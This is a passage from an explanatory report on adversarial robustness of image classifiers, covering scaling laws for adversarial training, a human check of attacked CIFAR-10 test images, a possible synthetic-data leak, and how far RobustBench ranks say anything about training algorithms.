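Bartoldson and colleagues found stronger returns, partly because they varied the amount and quality of the training data much more. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Almost every image appeared only once in training. The images came from seven generators and differed in quality, which they measured by FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

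One of their formulas describes the adversarial loss L of a network with N parameters after training on D images:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as it sees more images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. B and E both depend on image quality, and the fitted E is lower for better images. In their runs, training compute was close to 7,822 × N × D operations, so at fixed compute a larger network must train on fewer images. With high-quality images, the best split increases network size and image count at about the same rate, so four times the compute should go to roughly twice the parameters and twice the images.

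By this rule, the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%, used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training compute on a network with 79 million parameters and more images, and reached 71.59%. They then used more compute to train the 73.71% model. They estimated that halving the optimal network size, which also reduces the compute needed to run the model, requires only about 10% more training compute for the same loss.

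Leaderboard results so far give the two studies mixed support. The record rose from 71.07% to 73.71% after Debenedetti and colleagues warned that more compute brought little improvement. Some of that gain came from better allocation of compute, which their power law did not consider, and they had noted that extra data improved the returns. No downloadable model had passed 73.71% by March 2025. The nearest, at 73.10%, is a WideResNet-94-16 modified after training.

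Bartoldson and colleagues don't expect scaling to close the rest of the gap. Their formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs.

They suspected that the attack caused the limit, so three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record model got wrong. Their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, assuming people classify the other 7,371 images correctly. They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, partly using GPT-4's answers, because the attack had hidden the original object or made the image look like another class. Without those 727 images, the record model scores 79.49%.

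The study is small, and the researchers were its participants. Its correction also can't be applied to models trained with little compute, because attacks on less robust networks may produce fewer images that fool people.

### Synthetic images and the test set

The leading models trained on synthetic images from generators that had learned from CIFAR-10, and some of those images could lie very close to test images. Training on them could then raise a model's leaderboard score more than its robustness to new photographs. FGSM-RS, GradAlign, free training and YOPO used only the original training images, so the leaderboard may also exaggerate the gap between them and the leaders.

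The published results are compatible with such an effect but don't establish it. Bartoldson and colleagues found that better synthetic images gave more robust networks, and a model they trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%. The same pattern would appear without any leak if the better images were more representative of the true range of photographs.

Results with additional real images also suggest that the gains are mostly genuine. In a 2020 paper, before leading entries used synthetic data, the same WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them. This evidence is only partial, because real photographs can also resemble test images. A direct test would remove the synthetic images closest to the test set and retrain, or test the leading models on newly collected photographs.

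### What a rank can show about a training algorithm

A RobustBench score is good evidence of how robust a finished model is. RobustBench tests every model on a list with the same attack at the same radius, and anyone can download most of the models and repeat the test. The list is therefore useful to someone who needs a robust classifier and doesn't mind how much compute its training took.

A model's RobustBench rank is much weaker evidence about the algorithm that trained it than about the model itself. On the CIFAR-100 list, a multi-step model, the PreActResNet-18 of Rice and colleagues, ranks last of 38 with 18.95% robust accuracy. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the single-step method LIET reached 26.64% on a nearly identical network. Judging the two algorithms by rank would therefore be misleading.

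A model's rank also drops as higher-scoring models are submitted. The FGSM-RS model was 31st of 46 on CIFAR-10 in a late-2020 copy of the RobustBench website. By early 2024 it was 78th of 95, with the same score of 43.21%. Many of the new submissions above it used larger networks or extra data.

Comparing entries with the same network and no extra images removes some of these differences. On WideResNet-34-10, free training scores 41.47%, YOPO 44.83% and TRADES 53.08%. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (2020), another attempt at faster training, scores 51.12%, about two points below TRADES and seven above the original PGD model. So low-compute training can score above the mid-forties. But these entries still differ in training length, learning-rate schedule and stopping rule, none of which are on the list.

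Clean accuracy is hard to interpret for a similar reason. *VanillaBench* points out that RobustBench lacks ordinarily trained baselines. The CIFAR-10 list has only one, a WideResNet-28-10, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy the fast PreActResNet-18 lost compared with the same network trained ordinarily.

RobustBench would be more useful for comparing algorithms if submitters reported passes per image, total training images and GPU hours. Readers could then compare a 43% model that took minutes to train with a 74% model that took around 100,000 times as much compute, and find the best model for their budget.
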